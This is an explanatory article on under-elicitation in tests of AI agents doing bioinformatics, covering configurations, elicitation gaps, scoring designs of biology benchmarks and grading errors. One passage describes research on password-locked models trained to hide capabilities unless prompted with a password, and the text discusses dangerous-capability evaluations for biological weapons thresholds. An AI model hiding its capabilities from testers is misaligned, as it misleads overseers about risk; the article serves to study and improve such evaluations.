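# Under-elicitation in evaluations of AI agents on biology tasks

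## What an agent's biology score measures

Under-elicitation occurs when a tester runs an AI model under conditions that bring out less than the model can do, so that its score understates its ability. An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works through a task in repeated steps, calling tools such as a command line or a database and reading their results. Agents are especially prone to under-elicitation because their scores depend on the tools, the time limit and much else besides the model.

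Biologists now have agents carry out whole data analyses, and developers and policymakers use scores on biology tasks to judge what a model could contribute to research or to harm. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) warns that the meaning of these scores depends on design choices that testers often leave unstated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes systematic tests of agents' reliability as few and unstandardised.

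### An ordinary analysis

Suppose a biologist has disabled a gene in an animal and wants to know what else changed in its cells. Cells copy the genes they are using into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene roughly measures that gene's activity. RNA sequencing measures this amount using a machine that turns the RNA of each sample into millions of short strings of letters, called reads.

The analysis then runs in three stages. First, a program matches each read to its place in the animal's genome and counts the reads that fall on each gene, producing a count matrix with one row per gene and one column per sample. A statistical program then compares the altered animals with the normal ones and produces a differential expression table, which lists the size of each gene's change and a p-value corrected for the thousands of genes tested at once. The last stage compares the genes whose expression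 changed with a catalogue of pathways (groups of genes involved in the same function, such as repairing DNA) and identifies the pathways that contain more of these genes than expected by chance.

Each stage of the analysis uses the file from the stage before, so an error in one stage carries into the next. If an agent swaps the labels "altered" and "normal" in the count matrix, the program will give no error message, but every rise will appear as a fall in the table, and the agent will then report less active pathways as more active.

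*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from chains of this kind, taken from 20 published studies. It ranks the files an agent must produce, called artifacts, by their distance from the raw data. A count matrix has depth 1, a differential expression table depth 2, and a list of pathways depth 3 or more. One task concerns the loss of the gene *tcer-1* in the worm *C. elegans*. The agent receives reads from three samples of normal worms and three of each of two mutant strains. The instructions name the programs to use and define a changed gene as one whose RNA at least doubles or halves in both mutants, with a corrected p-value below 0.05. The real task adds a second kind of RNA and ends by combining the two data sets, whereas the simplified example ends with pathways. The agent must produce 14 data files and a written account of how it made them.

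### What the agent does with it

The agent framework, which many sources call a harness or a scaffold, is the software around the model. It first sends the model the task description. The model replies with text and, usually, a request to run a tool. The framework runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies again. In the RNA example, the first request might list the data folder and the second might open the sample sheet. Later, the agent starts matching reads to the genome, waits, and gets a memory error that it has to deal with before continuing.

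In the tests by Koch and colleagues the agent had five tools: a persistent command line, a Python interpreter, a text editor, a tool for requesting access to a web address, and a "submit" tool that ended the run. A grader then compared the files left on the machine with those of the original study. An average attempt took 695 model turns, 6.8 hours and 102 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. (That count includes the earlier conversation, which the model takes in again at every turn.)

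### Capability relative to a set of configurations

A configuration is the full test setup: model version, tools, framework, prompt, budget and safeguards. Koch and colleagues describe theirs in unusual detail. Each agent had 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory, a 500 GB disk and no graphics processor. It could work for up to 24 hours or 5,000 messages, with no fixed limit on tokens. The framework condensed the conversation whenever it reached 90% of the length the model can take in at once. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, and a web filter allowed software and reference genomes but blocked the original papers and their processed data.

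*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests similar analyses under different conditions from BixBench3. It poses each step as a separate message in one session, allows 30 minutes per message and blocks network access, so agents cannot download missing programs as they can in BixBench3. *OmicsBench* accordingly reports results for 14 pairs of model and framework, covering 12 models.

Elicitation is the work of finding a configuration that brings out a model's capabilities. Under-elicitation is testing a model in a configuration where it performs worse than it would in another one available to the relevant user. The definition mentions the user because somebody can always build a better setup, so the tester has to decide whose setups count.

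A little notation makes this precise. Let $S(c)$ be the true success rate of one model in configuration $c$ on a fixed set of tasks, meaning the rate that endlessly many attempts would give. Let $A$ be a set of configurations of that model. Its capability relative to $A$ is the best rate in the set,

$$C(A)=\max_{c\in A} S(c),$$

and the elicitation gap of a test is

$$C(A)-S(c_{\text{tested}}).$$

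In an invented example, a model completes the RNA analysis with a correct list of pathways in 10% of attempts when a novice works with it through a chat window and runs the commands by hand. A skilled bioinformatician who gives it a command line and the right programs gets 45%. A funded team that also builds its own framework and retrains the model on similar analyses gets 60%. If a tester measured 40%, the gap is 5 percentage points for the bioinformatician, 20 for the team and minus 30 for the novice. The negative gap means that the test overstates what the novice would get, because the tester's setup was better than anything the novice has. The model's "true capability" therefore has at least three possible values, depending on $A$.

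Enlarging $A$ never lowers $C(A)$, so the capability figure for a well-equipped user is also an upper bound for anyone whose options are a subset of that user's. Testers have only estimates of $S(c)$, so the best measured result tends to overstate $C(A)$. If ten configurations all have a true success rate of 40% and a tester makes 50 independent attempts with each, the best of the ten will show about 50% by luck.

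OmicsBench provides a real example. Anthropic's model Opus 5, running on a framework called OpenCode, averaged 0.57 out of 1 without feedback, and 0.67 when it was told that an answer had failed and allowed to try again, up to three attempts in all. If both configurations belong to $A$, the test without feedback has a gap of at least 0.10 (treating average scores as if they were success rates, which they are not quite). Whether the second configuration belongs to $A$ is debatable, because its feedback depends on an answer key. A biologist with a new data set has no such key and can give that sort of feedback only when a wrong result looks wrong.

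*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by a model's average performance rather than its maximum. The average, taken over a range of questions and prompts, must stay above a baseline and survive small changes of wording. A model that succeeds with one prompt in twenty could fail that test and still have a high $C(A)$. The average is suited to measuring how a model usually behaves, but the maximum is the right quantity for assessing the risk from a determined user, who will keep looking for the prompt that works. The same paper separates "latent" capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from "absent" ones, which need further training. This distinction also depends on $A$, since some users can train the model.

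Developers' safety policies identify the relevant users, but only loosely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies two thresholds from Meta's safety framework. One concerns medium-impact biological and chemical weapons and actors of low or moderate skill; the other concerns high-impact biological weapons and highly skilled actors. The thresholds require different sets $A$, so a score that is reassuring for the first could be useless for the second. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, quotes one that says elicitation effort should match the resources of the actors the developer is worried about. The review credits the policy for making this link but notes that it specifies little about those resources, which leaves $A$ vague even though the policy commits the developer to measuring $C(A)$.

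### Where the term comes from

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was using the phrase "elicitation gap" by March 2024. In an experiment published that month, METR (2024) ran a series of agents on 195 general tasks in programming, computer administration and question answering. The raw version of GPT-4, with only its initial training on text, succeeded on 5%. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, reached 30% in the same simple framework. METR then raised this to 38% by adding better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose among eight proposed actions at each step. The gain from OpenAI's further training was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while the gain from METR's additions was too small to rule out chance. The models are long obsolete and the tasks were not specifically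 biological, so the sizes of these gains do not carry over to current agents on biology tasks. But the experiment established how to measure such a gap, by holding the underlying model fixed and changing what surrounds it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The experimenters then tried to recover the good performance without the password, which let them test elicitation methods on a capability they knew the models had. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) credit METR, Apollo Research (which wrote of an "evals gap") and the UK's AI Security Institute with documenting under-elicitation in models. They conclude that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a test configuration.

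### Why a failure is harder to read than a success

If an agent produces a correct list of pathways from the reads, without guessing it or remembering it from the published paper, then the model can do the analysis in that configuration. One such success shows that $S(c)$ is above zero, but not whether the agent would succeed again.

A failure settles much less. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation that still lacks a diagnosis. In the RNA example at least six things could have gone wrong:

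- The model lacks biological knowledge. It does not take into account that the laboratory's method recorded which DNA strand each read came from, counts the wrong strand, and gets a nearly empty matrix.
- A tool is missing. The program that matches reads to the genome is not on the machine, and the agent has no way to fetch it.
- The framework has a fault. It cuts off the end of the task description, say, where the required files are listed.
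- The budget runs out while the reads of the last sample are still being matched.
- The model refuses, or a safeguard blocks it, because something in the request resembles dangerous work.
- The grader makes an error, and marks a correct table wrong because it uses another accepted name for a gene.

Only the first of these is about biology, and even that one depends partly on the configuration, because an agent that can open the program's manual may find the right setting there.

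In guidelines that accompanied its experiment, METR (2024) proposed sorting failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Refusals, software bugs and wrongly set limits are "spurious", and the tester should fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept is "real", and the failure counts once the tester has made an honest attempt to fix it on practice tasks. Some failures fall in between. For example, an agent that checks every step so carefully that it uses up its budget is easy to correct on one task, but the same correction may hurt its performance on another. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet fully tested.

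Some failures are hard to classify. On one BixBench3 task, Claude Opus 5 replaced the required column names with its own, and the grader treated those columns as missing. Similar slips on two other tasks helped put it seventh of 13 models, with a score of 0.41. When Koch and colleagues dropped the three tasks for every model, it came second, at 0.455 against the leader's 0.458. They fairly class the slips as failures to follow instructions, which most other models avoided. But the practical effect of the wrong column names would depend on how the file was used, since a biologist could have renamed the columns in a minute, while a script expecting the required names would have crashed.

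Dependency chains make diagnosis harder still, because an early failure hides any later ones. If the agent never gets the matching program to run, the tester learns nothing about the agent's statistics. Koch and colleagues found that wrong settings for the right method were less common among the lowest-scoring attempts than among attempts overall, probably because the lowest-scoring attempts failed before settings mattered.

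### Who needs the number

For a developer who wants to rule out a dangerous capability, the more serious error is a score that is too low. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind treats a model's poor performance on tasks that stand in for a harmful activity as evidence that the model cannot support that activity and needs no special safeguards. This argument fails if the model did badly for any of the other five reasons in the list. Shah and colleagues therefore want the score to reflect the enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, though they grant that nobody knows how much elicitation is enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written for cyberattacks, adds that the developer should document its elicitation and let outsiders review that record along with transcripts of the runs. In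 biology, such scores already feed into release decisions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that major AI firms run its benchmark of agents' biosecurity-relevant skills before releasing a model.

For a laboratory choosing an assistant, a score that is too high is a greater risk than one that is too low, because the laboratory may spend months of bench work on a pathway the agent listed by mistake. The laboratory needs $S(c)$ for the configuration it will run, together with the price, and has little use for $C(A)$ over everything a funded team could build. The price can vary far more than the score. In OmicsBench without feedback, Shaked and Nagisetty found that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 12 times as much as MiniMax-M3 and scored 0.01 higher.

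Forecasters compare scores over time, so a constant error matters less to them than one that changes. When a new model arrives together with a better framework, the rise in the score reflects both, and a forecaster who credits all of it to the model will extrapolate incorrectly. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel discuss one way to put both on a common scale, which is to express the gain from tools, frameworks or fine-tuning as the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask what biology benchmark data can reveal about what AI can do now that it could not do before.

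Published papers often give too little detail to separate the effect of the model from that of the setup. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Of the full papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was switched on.

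## How long-horizon bioinformatics tasks are scored

A long-horizon task, like the RNA analysis, has many dependent steps. By the end of a run, the agent has issued hundreds of commands, written many files and usually reached a conclusion. The benchmark's designers decide which of these earn credit. The grader can compare the agent's data files with published ones, mark each step separately, check only the final answer, or award points from a rubric (a list of what good work should contain). The same run may earn most of the marks under one design and none under another.

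### Comparing files with the published ones

In BixBench3, released in August 2026, Koch and colleagues give the agent a four-part prompt and raw data averaging 67 GB per task. General instructions describe the machine and its rules, and a research objective states the biological question. Method guidance names the programs, settings and comparisons to use, and a list of required outputs gives the location, format and columns of each file the agent must submit. The 20 studies require 138 files in total, with at least four per study.

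The guidance has to be this detailed because the grader compares each file with the one the original scientists published, so an agent that chose a different but valid method would get different numbers and lose credit. The drawback is that the benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a plan, but not whether it could have made one. Any mistake in the original study also becomes part of the answer key.

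The grader has four measures and applies those that suit the file. For names, such as the genes that label the rows of a count matrix, it uses F1. This combines precision $P$, the share of the agent's entries that are in the published file, with recall $R$, the share of the published entries that the agent found:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If both matrices have 20,000 genes and share 19,000, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a high score by padding its list. An agent that guesses broadly and submits 1,000 genes, including all 100 on the published list, has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.10 and its F1 is only 0.18.

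When the file assigns labels, such as a type for each cell, the grader computes F1 for each label and averages the scores, so a rare cell type counts as much as a common one.

For numbers it uses Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. Writing $x$ for the published values and $y$ for the agent's, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, variances $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$, and covariance $s_{xy}$,

$$\rho_c=\frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}.$$

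The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, while concordance measures how close they are to being equal. Suppose five genes have published counts of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the agent counts every read twice and gets 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. On a logarithmic scale (base 2), the published values are 1 to 5 and the agent's are 2 to 6. The ordinary correlation is 1, but both variances and the covariance are 2 and the means differ by 1, so the concordance is 0.80. A real matrix has a much wider range of counts, so the same error would lower its concordance by less.

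The fourth measure is for regions of the genome, such as stretches of DNA where a protein binds. Two laboratories rarely place the edges of such a region at the same letter, so the grader counts two regions as a match if their overlap covers at least a set fraction of each, and then computes F1 from the matches. If the published region runs from position 1,000 to 1,500 and the agent reports 1,000 to 3,000, the overlap covers all of the published region but only a quarter of the agent's, so a rule requiring half would not count them as a match.

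The grader multiplies the measures that apply to a file, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. If the matrix above, with a row F1 of 0.95, contains every sample, its column F1 is 1.00. With a concordance of 0.84, the product is 0.95 × 1.00 × 0.84 = 0.798, so the file fails and gets no credit, the same as a missing file. With a concordance of 0.85, the product is 0.808 and the file passes. Small losses on several measures can also make a file fail, since three measures of 0.92 each multiply to 0.78.

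Koch and colleagues set the threshold by asking experts to rate 25 files generated by GLM 5.2 from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 meant that the file differed from the published one in ways that didn't change its main interpretation. Files rated 4 or 5 had an average product of 0.80. The threshold therefore rests on a small sample from one model, and it is debatable whether it is too strict.

A task's score is the share of its files that pass, and a model's score is the average over the 20 tasks. A file in a four-file task therefore counts three and a half times as much as one in the 14-file worm task. The agent must also submit a written account of its methods, but this does not count toward the score.

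### Marking each step in one session

OmicsBench (October 2026) has 97 tasks divided into 662 subtasks. Shaked and Nagisetty first give the agent a description of the data, then send it the subtasks one message at a time. For each subtask, the agent writes a short answer file, and the grader marks whatever is in that file when the agent stops or its time runs out. The agent keeps its earlier files and reasoning from one subtask to the next.

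One task concerns human kidney cells. Among the cells that line part of the kidney's tubes, a few have switched to an unusual state in which they make a protein called VCAM1. The agent receives two data sets, one on gene activity and one on how accessible the DNA around each gene is. It must:

1. list the 15 genes most raised and the 15 most lowered in the unusual cells;
2. say in which direction four named genes change as cells enter the state;
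3. find the regulatory proteins whose activity is lost or gained;
4. pick the active biological processes from a list of options;
5. check whether the DNA around the genes from step 2 becomes more or less accessible.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 build on step 1, and step 5 builds on step 2, so the longest chain in this five-subtask task is three subtasks. The median OmicsBench task has seven subtasks and a longest chain of three.

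An answer file can have several fields, each with its own grader, which compares the field with an answer key and gives a mark $q$ between 0 and 1. If subtask $j$ has $m_j$ graders and the task has $N$ subtasks, then the subtask score $t_j$ and the task score $T$ are plain averages:

$$t_j=\frac{q_{j1}+q_{j2}+\dots+q_{jm_j}}{m_j},\qquad T=\frac{t_1+t_2+\dots+t_N}{N}.$$

If the two gene lists in the first step earn 0.8 and 0.6, the step earns their average, 0.7. If the other four steps earn 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the task score is the average of all five steps, 0.5. Unlike in BixBench3, a nearly right answer earns nearly full credit.

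Shaked and Nagisetty wrote 58 graders, each for one kind of answer. The one for pathway lists, for example, requires the pathways to match, compares their p-values on a logarithmic scale and ignores their order. The gene grader looks up each name in a public database and compares the records. CD274 is also called PD-L1 and B7-H1, so a program that compared spellings would reject two of these three correct answers. Other graders use similar databases for organisms, metabolites, microRNAs (short RNAs that regulate genes) and antimicrobial resistance genes. BixBench3 avoids the problem by telling the agent in the prompt which identifiers to use.

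In 177 of the 662 subtasks, the agent only has to choose from a closed set of options. It can earn some credit on these by guessing, so the baseline for guessing is slightly above zero.

### Checking only the final answer

Benchmark designers who want the agent to choose its own method cannot specify the intermediate files, so they usually ask a question with one checkable answer and ignore how the agent reached it.

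Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that experts wrote around facts that do not depend on anyone's analysis. For example, the agent might receive RNA data from altered and normal samples and have to name the gene that the experimenters disabled, or it might have to identify a virus in a patient's sample that a laboratory test has already identified. The agent can install software and download reference data from public databases, and it gets credit for the right answer whatever method it uses. Because the answer comes from the experiment, a question can be too hard for any human analyst to solve.

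Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts. Seventy-six were solved by at least one expert, and 23 by none. Each question's author had to submit a worked demonstration that the signal was present in the data, but checking that a known answer fits is much easier than finding it, so some of the 23 may be impossible to solve in practice.

The company LatchBio has built two benchmarks in which an agent must reach a scientific conclusion instead of reporting a fact about the sample. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, SpatialBench-Long (May 2026), which has 24 tasks on data that record where in a tissue each gene is active. In one task, the agent gets data from mouse lung tumours and their metastases, including inherited marks in the DNA that show which tumour cells are related. It must decide which gene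 programs (groups of genes active together) characterise the parts of the original tumour most closely related to the metastases. The agent answers by choosing programs from a fixed list and giving a direction for each, such as "low oxygen response, raised". Several other programs on the list are plausible in a spreading cancer but not supported by these data. A run passes only if the whole answer is right.

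Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *scBench-Long*, apply the same scheme to 21 tasks on single-cell data, which measure gene activity cell by cell. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* says that the answer list often consists of marker names and symbols for direction. In both benchmarks, the designers kept a published claim only if they could reproduce it from the data given to the agent. In one scBench-Long task, they also swapped two labels in the sample information without changing the measurements, to see whether agents would notice. Many agents either restored the biology they expected or only partly followed the data.

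SpatialBench-Long does not score intermediate steps, because describing them would have shown the agent how to do the analysis. The same objection applies to OmicsBench, where each message tells the agent what to do next, and to BixBench3, which gives guidance on methods. An agent could do well on both and still be poor at planning an analysis.

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) raises another difficulty with real data, which is that each step of an analysis may allow an equally defensible choice that the designer did not foresee. If the chance of this is 20% per step and each such choice changes the final answer, then after three steps 49% of sound analyses will disagree with the answer key. Adding steps would therefore make such a benchmark harder even if agents made no mistakes.

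GeneBench-Pro (June 2026) uses simulated data, so that exactly what the data contain is known. Each of its 129 problems asks for an estimate and has between 3 and 13 points where a plausible wrong choice changes the result. In an example about a fictional disease gene, the agent receives five tables from a genetic screening program and must calculate the risk that remains for a couple after one partner tests negative. It has to decide which test signals indicate a real carrier, work out from control samples how often the test misses one, and average over all potential partners, not only the tested ones. A shortcut at any of these steps leads to a clearly different number. A run passes if the agent's estimates are within a tolerance of the target.

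The target is the estimate that a correct analysis of the simulated data would give, which can differ from the number fed into the simulation. If the simulation assumes that 2% of people are carriers but happens to generate 23 carriers among 1,000 people, the target is 2.3%.

External experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found some where the prompt allowed more than one answer or the reference method contained an error. Li and Ho clarified or rebuilt those problems. It is unclear how well success on simulated data predicts success on real data, a drawback Anthropic notes about another benchmark.

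### Judging the work against a rubric

A rubric gives credit for the quality of the work. Experts list what a good analysis or answer should contain, and a judge awards points for each item. LifeSciBench uses expert rubrics instead of an exact answer key. With a rubric, the judge can give credit for a good answer that nobody anticipated, or for sound reasoning that ended in a wrong conclusion. But someone has to judge every run. Human experts can do this for 25 files, as in BixBench3, but hardly for the 1,794 files that its 13 models had to produce.

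For the two LatchBio benchmarks, the designers wrote a rubric for each task, listing the decisions that any sound analysis has to get right, and had four language models mark the agents' transcripts against it. These marks do not count toward the benchmark score. On SpatialBench-Long, Diks and colleagues collected marks for 792 runs, of which 47 (5.9%) had passed on the final answer. Among the runs marked by all four models, 94.2% earned some credit. Runs that passed averaged 72.2%, and runs that failed averaged 45.8%. On scBench-Long, the averages were 75.9% and 58.7%. Most failed runs therefore contained work that the models marked as correct.

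It is unclear how far to trust the size of those marks. The four judges agreed closely on SpatialBench-Long, with an average correlation of 0.93, but they could share a bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the best pass rate on that benchmark, with 8 of 72 runs, and got an average mark of 46.5%. GPT-5.4 passed half as often in the same framework and averaged about 63%. All four judges were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and the agents built on those companies' models received the highest marks. Diks and colleagues found large differences between models even after adjusting for the task and the result, and mention judge style as a possible reason. Alternatively, these agents may have done better work up to the last step. The marks alone are not enough to separate the two explanations, which is a good reason to keep using them only as a diagnostic.

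### What a chain of steps does to the score

Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the steps are independent, and one error spoils everything that depends on it. The chance that a chain of $n$ steps ends in the right answer is $0.9^n$, which is 73% for three steps and 48% for seven. If the benchmark gives credit for each correct step instead, the expected score on a chain with per-step reliability $p$ is

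$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p^{k},$$

because step $k$ is right only if it and the $k-1$ steps before it all went well. For seven steps at 90% this comes to 67%.

| Reliability per step | Right final answer, 3 steps | Right final answer, 7 steps | Average share of steps right, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1% | 14% |
| 80% | 51% | 21% | 45% |
| 90% | 73% | 48% | 67% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% | 82% |

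A final-answer score is most sensitive to improvement when the agent is already good. On a seven-step chain, raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% more than doubles the success rate. Raising it from 30% to 50% only moves the success rate from about 0% to 1%, although the average share of steps completed before the first error rises from 6% to 14%. A tester who uses a final-answer benchmark to check whether better tools bring out more of a weak model's ability could therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the tools did not help.

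Real tasks branch, which weakens the effect. In the kidney task, with 90% accuracy per step, an agent gets the first subtask right 90% of the time, each of the three that build on it 81% of the time, and the last one 73% of the time. Its average score is 81%. It would score 73% if only the last answer counted, and it has a 59% chance of getting all five right. BixBench3 falls between these designs, since an agent gets credit for files from early in the chain even if later ones fail, but gets no partial credit for any single file.

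Shaked and Nagisetty's results show how much partial credit a cut-off can remove. Without feedback, their model and framework pairs averaged 0.43 to 0.57. In the runs that allowed retries, only 15 to 24% of subtasks reached 0.7 on the first attempt. That percentage excludes closed-choice subtasks, which explains some of the difference, but much of the average must still come from partly right answers.

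The arithmetic is also valid only if all tasks are equally hard, and they are not. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's framework Claude Code, passed 16 of 63 runs on scBench-Long, with three runs for each of the 21 tasks. If every run had had the same 25.4% chance of passing, about 12 tasks would have had at least one pass, and probably none would have had three. Diks and colleagues report 8 tasks with at least one pass and 2 with three. Because the passes were concentrated in a few tasks, the seventh root of the average pass rate should not be taken as the model's reliability per step.

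### Published results

These are the best published results, with the dates of publication:

| Benchmark | Source | What earns credit | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench | Anthropic, April 2026 | Right final answer | 30% on the 23 questions that no expert solved (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| SpatialBench-Long | Diks and colleagues, May 2026 | Exact final answer | 11.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.5 in two frameworks) |
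| scBench-Long | Diks and colleagues, June 2026 | Exact final answer | 25.4% (Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code) |
| GeneBench-Pro | Li and Ho, June 2026 | Final estimate within tolerance | 31.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol Pro) |
| BixBench3 | Koch and colleagues, August 2026 | Share of files that pass | 0.48 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| OmicsBench | Shaked and Nagisetty, October 2026 | Average over graded steps | 0.57 without feedback (Claude Opus 5) |

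The rows do not cover the same models. The newest models in SpatialBench-Long's runs are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whereas the BixBench3 runs include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 appears in three of the six rows and scored 0.46 on BixBench3, 25.4% on scBench-Long and 16.0% on GeneBench-Pro. One would expect this order from the scoring, since BixBench3 gives partial credit, but the tasks and frameworks also differ, and nobody has graded one set of runs under all the scoring designs.

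Agents can score well on benchmarks that grade only the final answer. CompBioBench is a set of 100 problems from Genentech and Roche, each with a single correct answer, and Anthropic cites a score of 81% on it for Claude Opus 4.6. On scBench-Long, the same model passed 5 of 63 runs in one framework and 6 in another. Both benchmarks check only the end result, so the difference in scores must come mostly from the problems.

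Small score differences in the table's underlying results mean little. BixBench3's top four models scored 0.48, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.46, on 20 tasks with one attempt each. The 95% confidence interval for the leader on scBench-Long runs from 16% to 37%, and is probably still too narrow, because it was calculated as if three attempts at the same task were independent.

An average score can also mix reliable successes with lucky ones. Anthropic ran every BioMysteryBench question five times. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved a question at least once, it solved it at least four times in 86% of cases if human experts had also solved the question, but in only 44% of cases if they had not. (Claude Mythos Preview did this analysis, and Anthropic's researchers judged it sound.) The model therefore could not reliably repeat many of its successes on questions the experts had not solved.

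BixBench3 offers the most direct test of whether errors simply build up over a chain of steps, because Koch and colleagues report results by distance from the raw data. If errors did simply build up, the pass rate would fall at every step. Averaged over the 13 models, it was 0.30 for files made directly from the raw data, 0.44 for files two steps away and 0.24 for files three or more steps away. The paper's abstract combines the first two groups into 0.36, which makes the pattern look like a steady decline.

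The rise at the second step, even though those files depend on earlier ones, is probably partly because a file can fail the grader and still be good enough to build on. The agent that counted every read twice would have a count matrix with the wrong scale, and might fail on it. But the next file compares mutant worms with normal ones, and doubling both counts leaves the ratio unchanged. Files at different steps also come from different mixes of studies and are scored with different combinations of the four measures, so some of the difference may be unrelated to dependence. OmicsBench gives clearer evidence that dependence lowers scores. Every model and framework pair scored lower on subtasks that build on earlier answers than on other subtasks, and every pair lost 0.06 to 0.12 between the first message of a session and the second.

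Data size affected scores in BixBench3 more than the number of steps did. Models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on tasks with 50 to 100 GB, and 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 GB. Koch and colleagues suggest that large data sets, like long chains of steps, give early errors more time to accumulate. Low scores on the largest tasks may also partly reflect the machine's fixed disk, memory and 24-hour limit.

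## Scoring errors that understate or overstate capability

Graders understate a model's capability when they reject sound work and overstate it when they accept unsound work. Better tools or prompts won't correct either error, because the fault is in the grading. A tester who misses a grading error may spend weeks trying to improve an agent when the problem is a wrong answer key.

### Right content in the wrong format

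Claude Opus 5 lost marks in BixBench3 for its column names. In an example from Koch and colleagues, a task on plant immunity required names such as "col0_tpm", but the model used plain strain labels such as "Col-0".

The published averages give a rough idea of the cost. Opus 5's averages with and without the three affected tasks imply a score of about 0.13 on those three, against about 0.6 for the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Opus 5 had done as well there, its overall score would have been about 0.48, level with the leader. (Some of its files may have failed for other reasons too.)

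Whether following a format is part of the capability depends on what the user could add. If the user could write a short program that checks the column names and sends bad files back to the agent, the lost marks reflect under-elicitation, and the score with corrected names is the better estimate of what that user would get. For a laboratory that will run the agent unattended without such a check, the lower score is the better estimate. Testers can report both scores without new runs by renaming the columns and regrading the files.

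Sometimes a grader fails an agent that followed the instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a general benchmark of scientific data analysis, that asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules. The grading program searches the list for a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that lists the drugs in SMILES fails. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (DeepAutonomy Team, 2026) reports that some answers on LAB-Bench2, a benchmark of questions about practical biology, failed because of their units, precision or sequence formatting even though the main analysis was largely correct.

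### A pass mark that fails acceptable work

BixBench3's pass mark of 0.80 is the mean score of the files that expert reviewers found acceptable. Unless all those files have the same score, some fall below the mean, so the mark must fail some acceptable work. For example, if six of ten acceptable files score 0.95 and the other four score 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45, the mean is 0.80 and those four fail.

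Koch and colleagues plot the scores of the 25 reviewed files but do not state how many acceptable files fell below the cut-off. That count would not generalize to the whole benchmark anyway, because they picked the 25 from 171 files to span the range of scores, not to reflect how often each score occurs. The experts' ratings and the automatic scores ranked the files similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.76, which is good evidence for the automatic scores but not for the cut-off.

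Setting the pass mark at the mean of acceptable work also ignores the files that the experts rejected. A sounder method would use both groups to choose a mark that balances acceptable files failed against unacceptable files passed. Koch and colleagues interpret the top score of 0.48 to mean that 48% of the files kept the biological meaning of the originals. The true share could be higher or lower, but higher is more likely because the mark was set at the mean of acceptable work.

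Shaked and Nagisetty used judgement alone to set OmicsBench's threshold of 0.7, which decides whether an agent has to retry. They wanted to avoid failing an answer for one extra gene, as a threshold of 1 would, or passing a mostly wrong answer, as a threshold of 0.5 might.

### Valid methods that give another answer

BixBench3's method guidance keeps agents from failing because they chose a defensible alternative, but it also gives the right choice to agents that would have compared the worm strains the wrong way round or failed to correct their p-values. The score therefore probably overstates how well an agent would do for a novice who could not write that guidance. It overstates little for an expert, who would write the guidance anyway. The guidance can also lower a score when an agent would have carried out a different method well but makes mistakes with the required one.

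FutureHouse and collaborators released the original BixBench in 2025. Its 205 questions ask for short answers from real data sets, but some leave out details needed to answer them. According to Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), these include whether "benign" covers samples labelled "likely benign", and which of two standard kinds of pathway analysis to use. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a question about the average of a quality measure over "all 5 trees" (diagrams of how species are related), for which the agent received substantially more than five tree files. If there had been ten, there would have been 252 ways to choose five.

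The DeepAutonomy Team found similar gaps when it audited BixBench before testing its own agent. The rules for excluding samples, the denominator of a percentage or the version of a database sometimes appeared only in the original analyst's notebook, not in the question. An agent can do everything right and still miss an answer that depends on one of these details.

### Errors in the answer key

Phylo, a company that develops an agent called Biomni Lab, also found that some of BixBench's reference answers were wrong. Some reference analyses had used DESeq2, a program designed for raw counts, on already normalised data. Others had dropped samples for no stated reason or used a different file from the one in the question.

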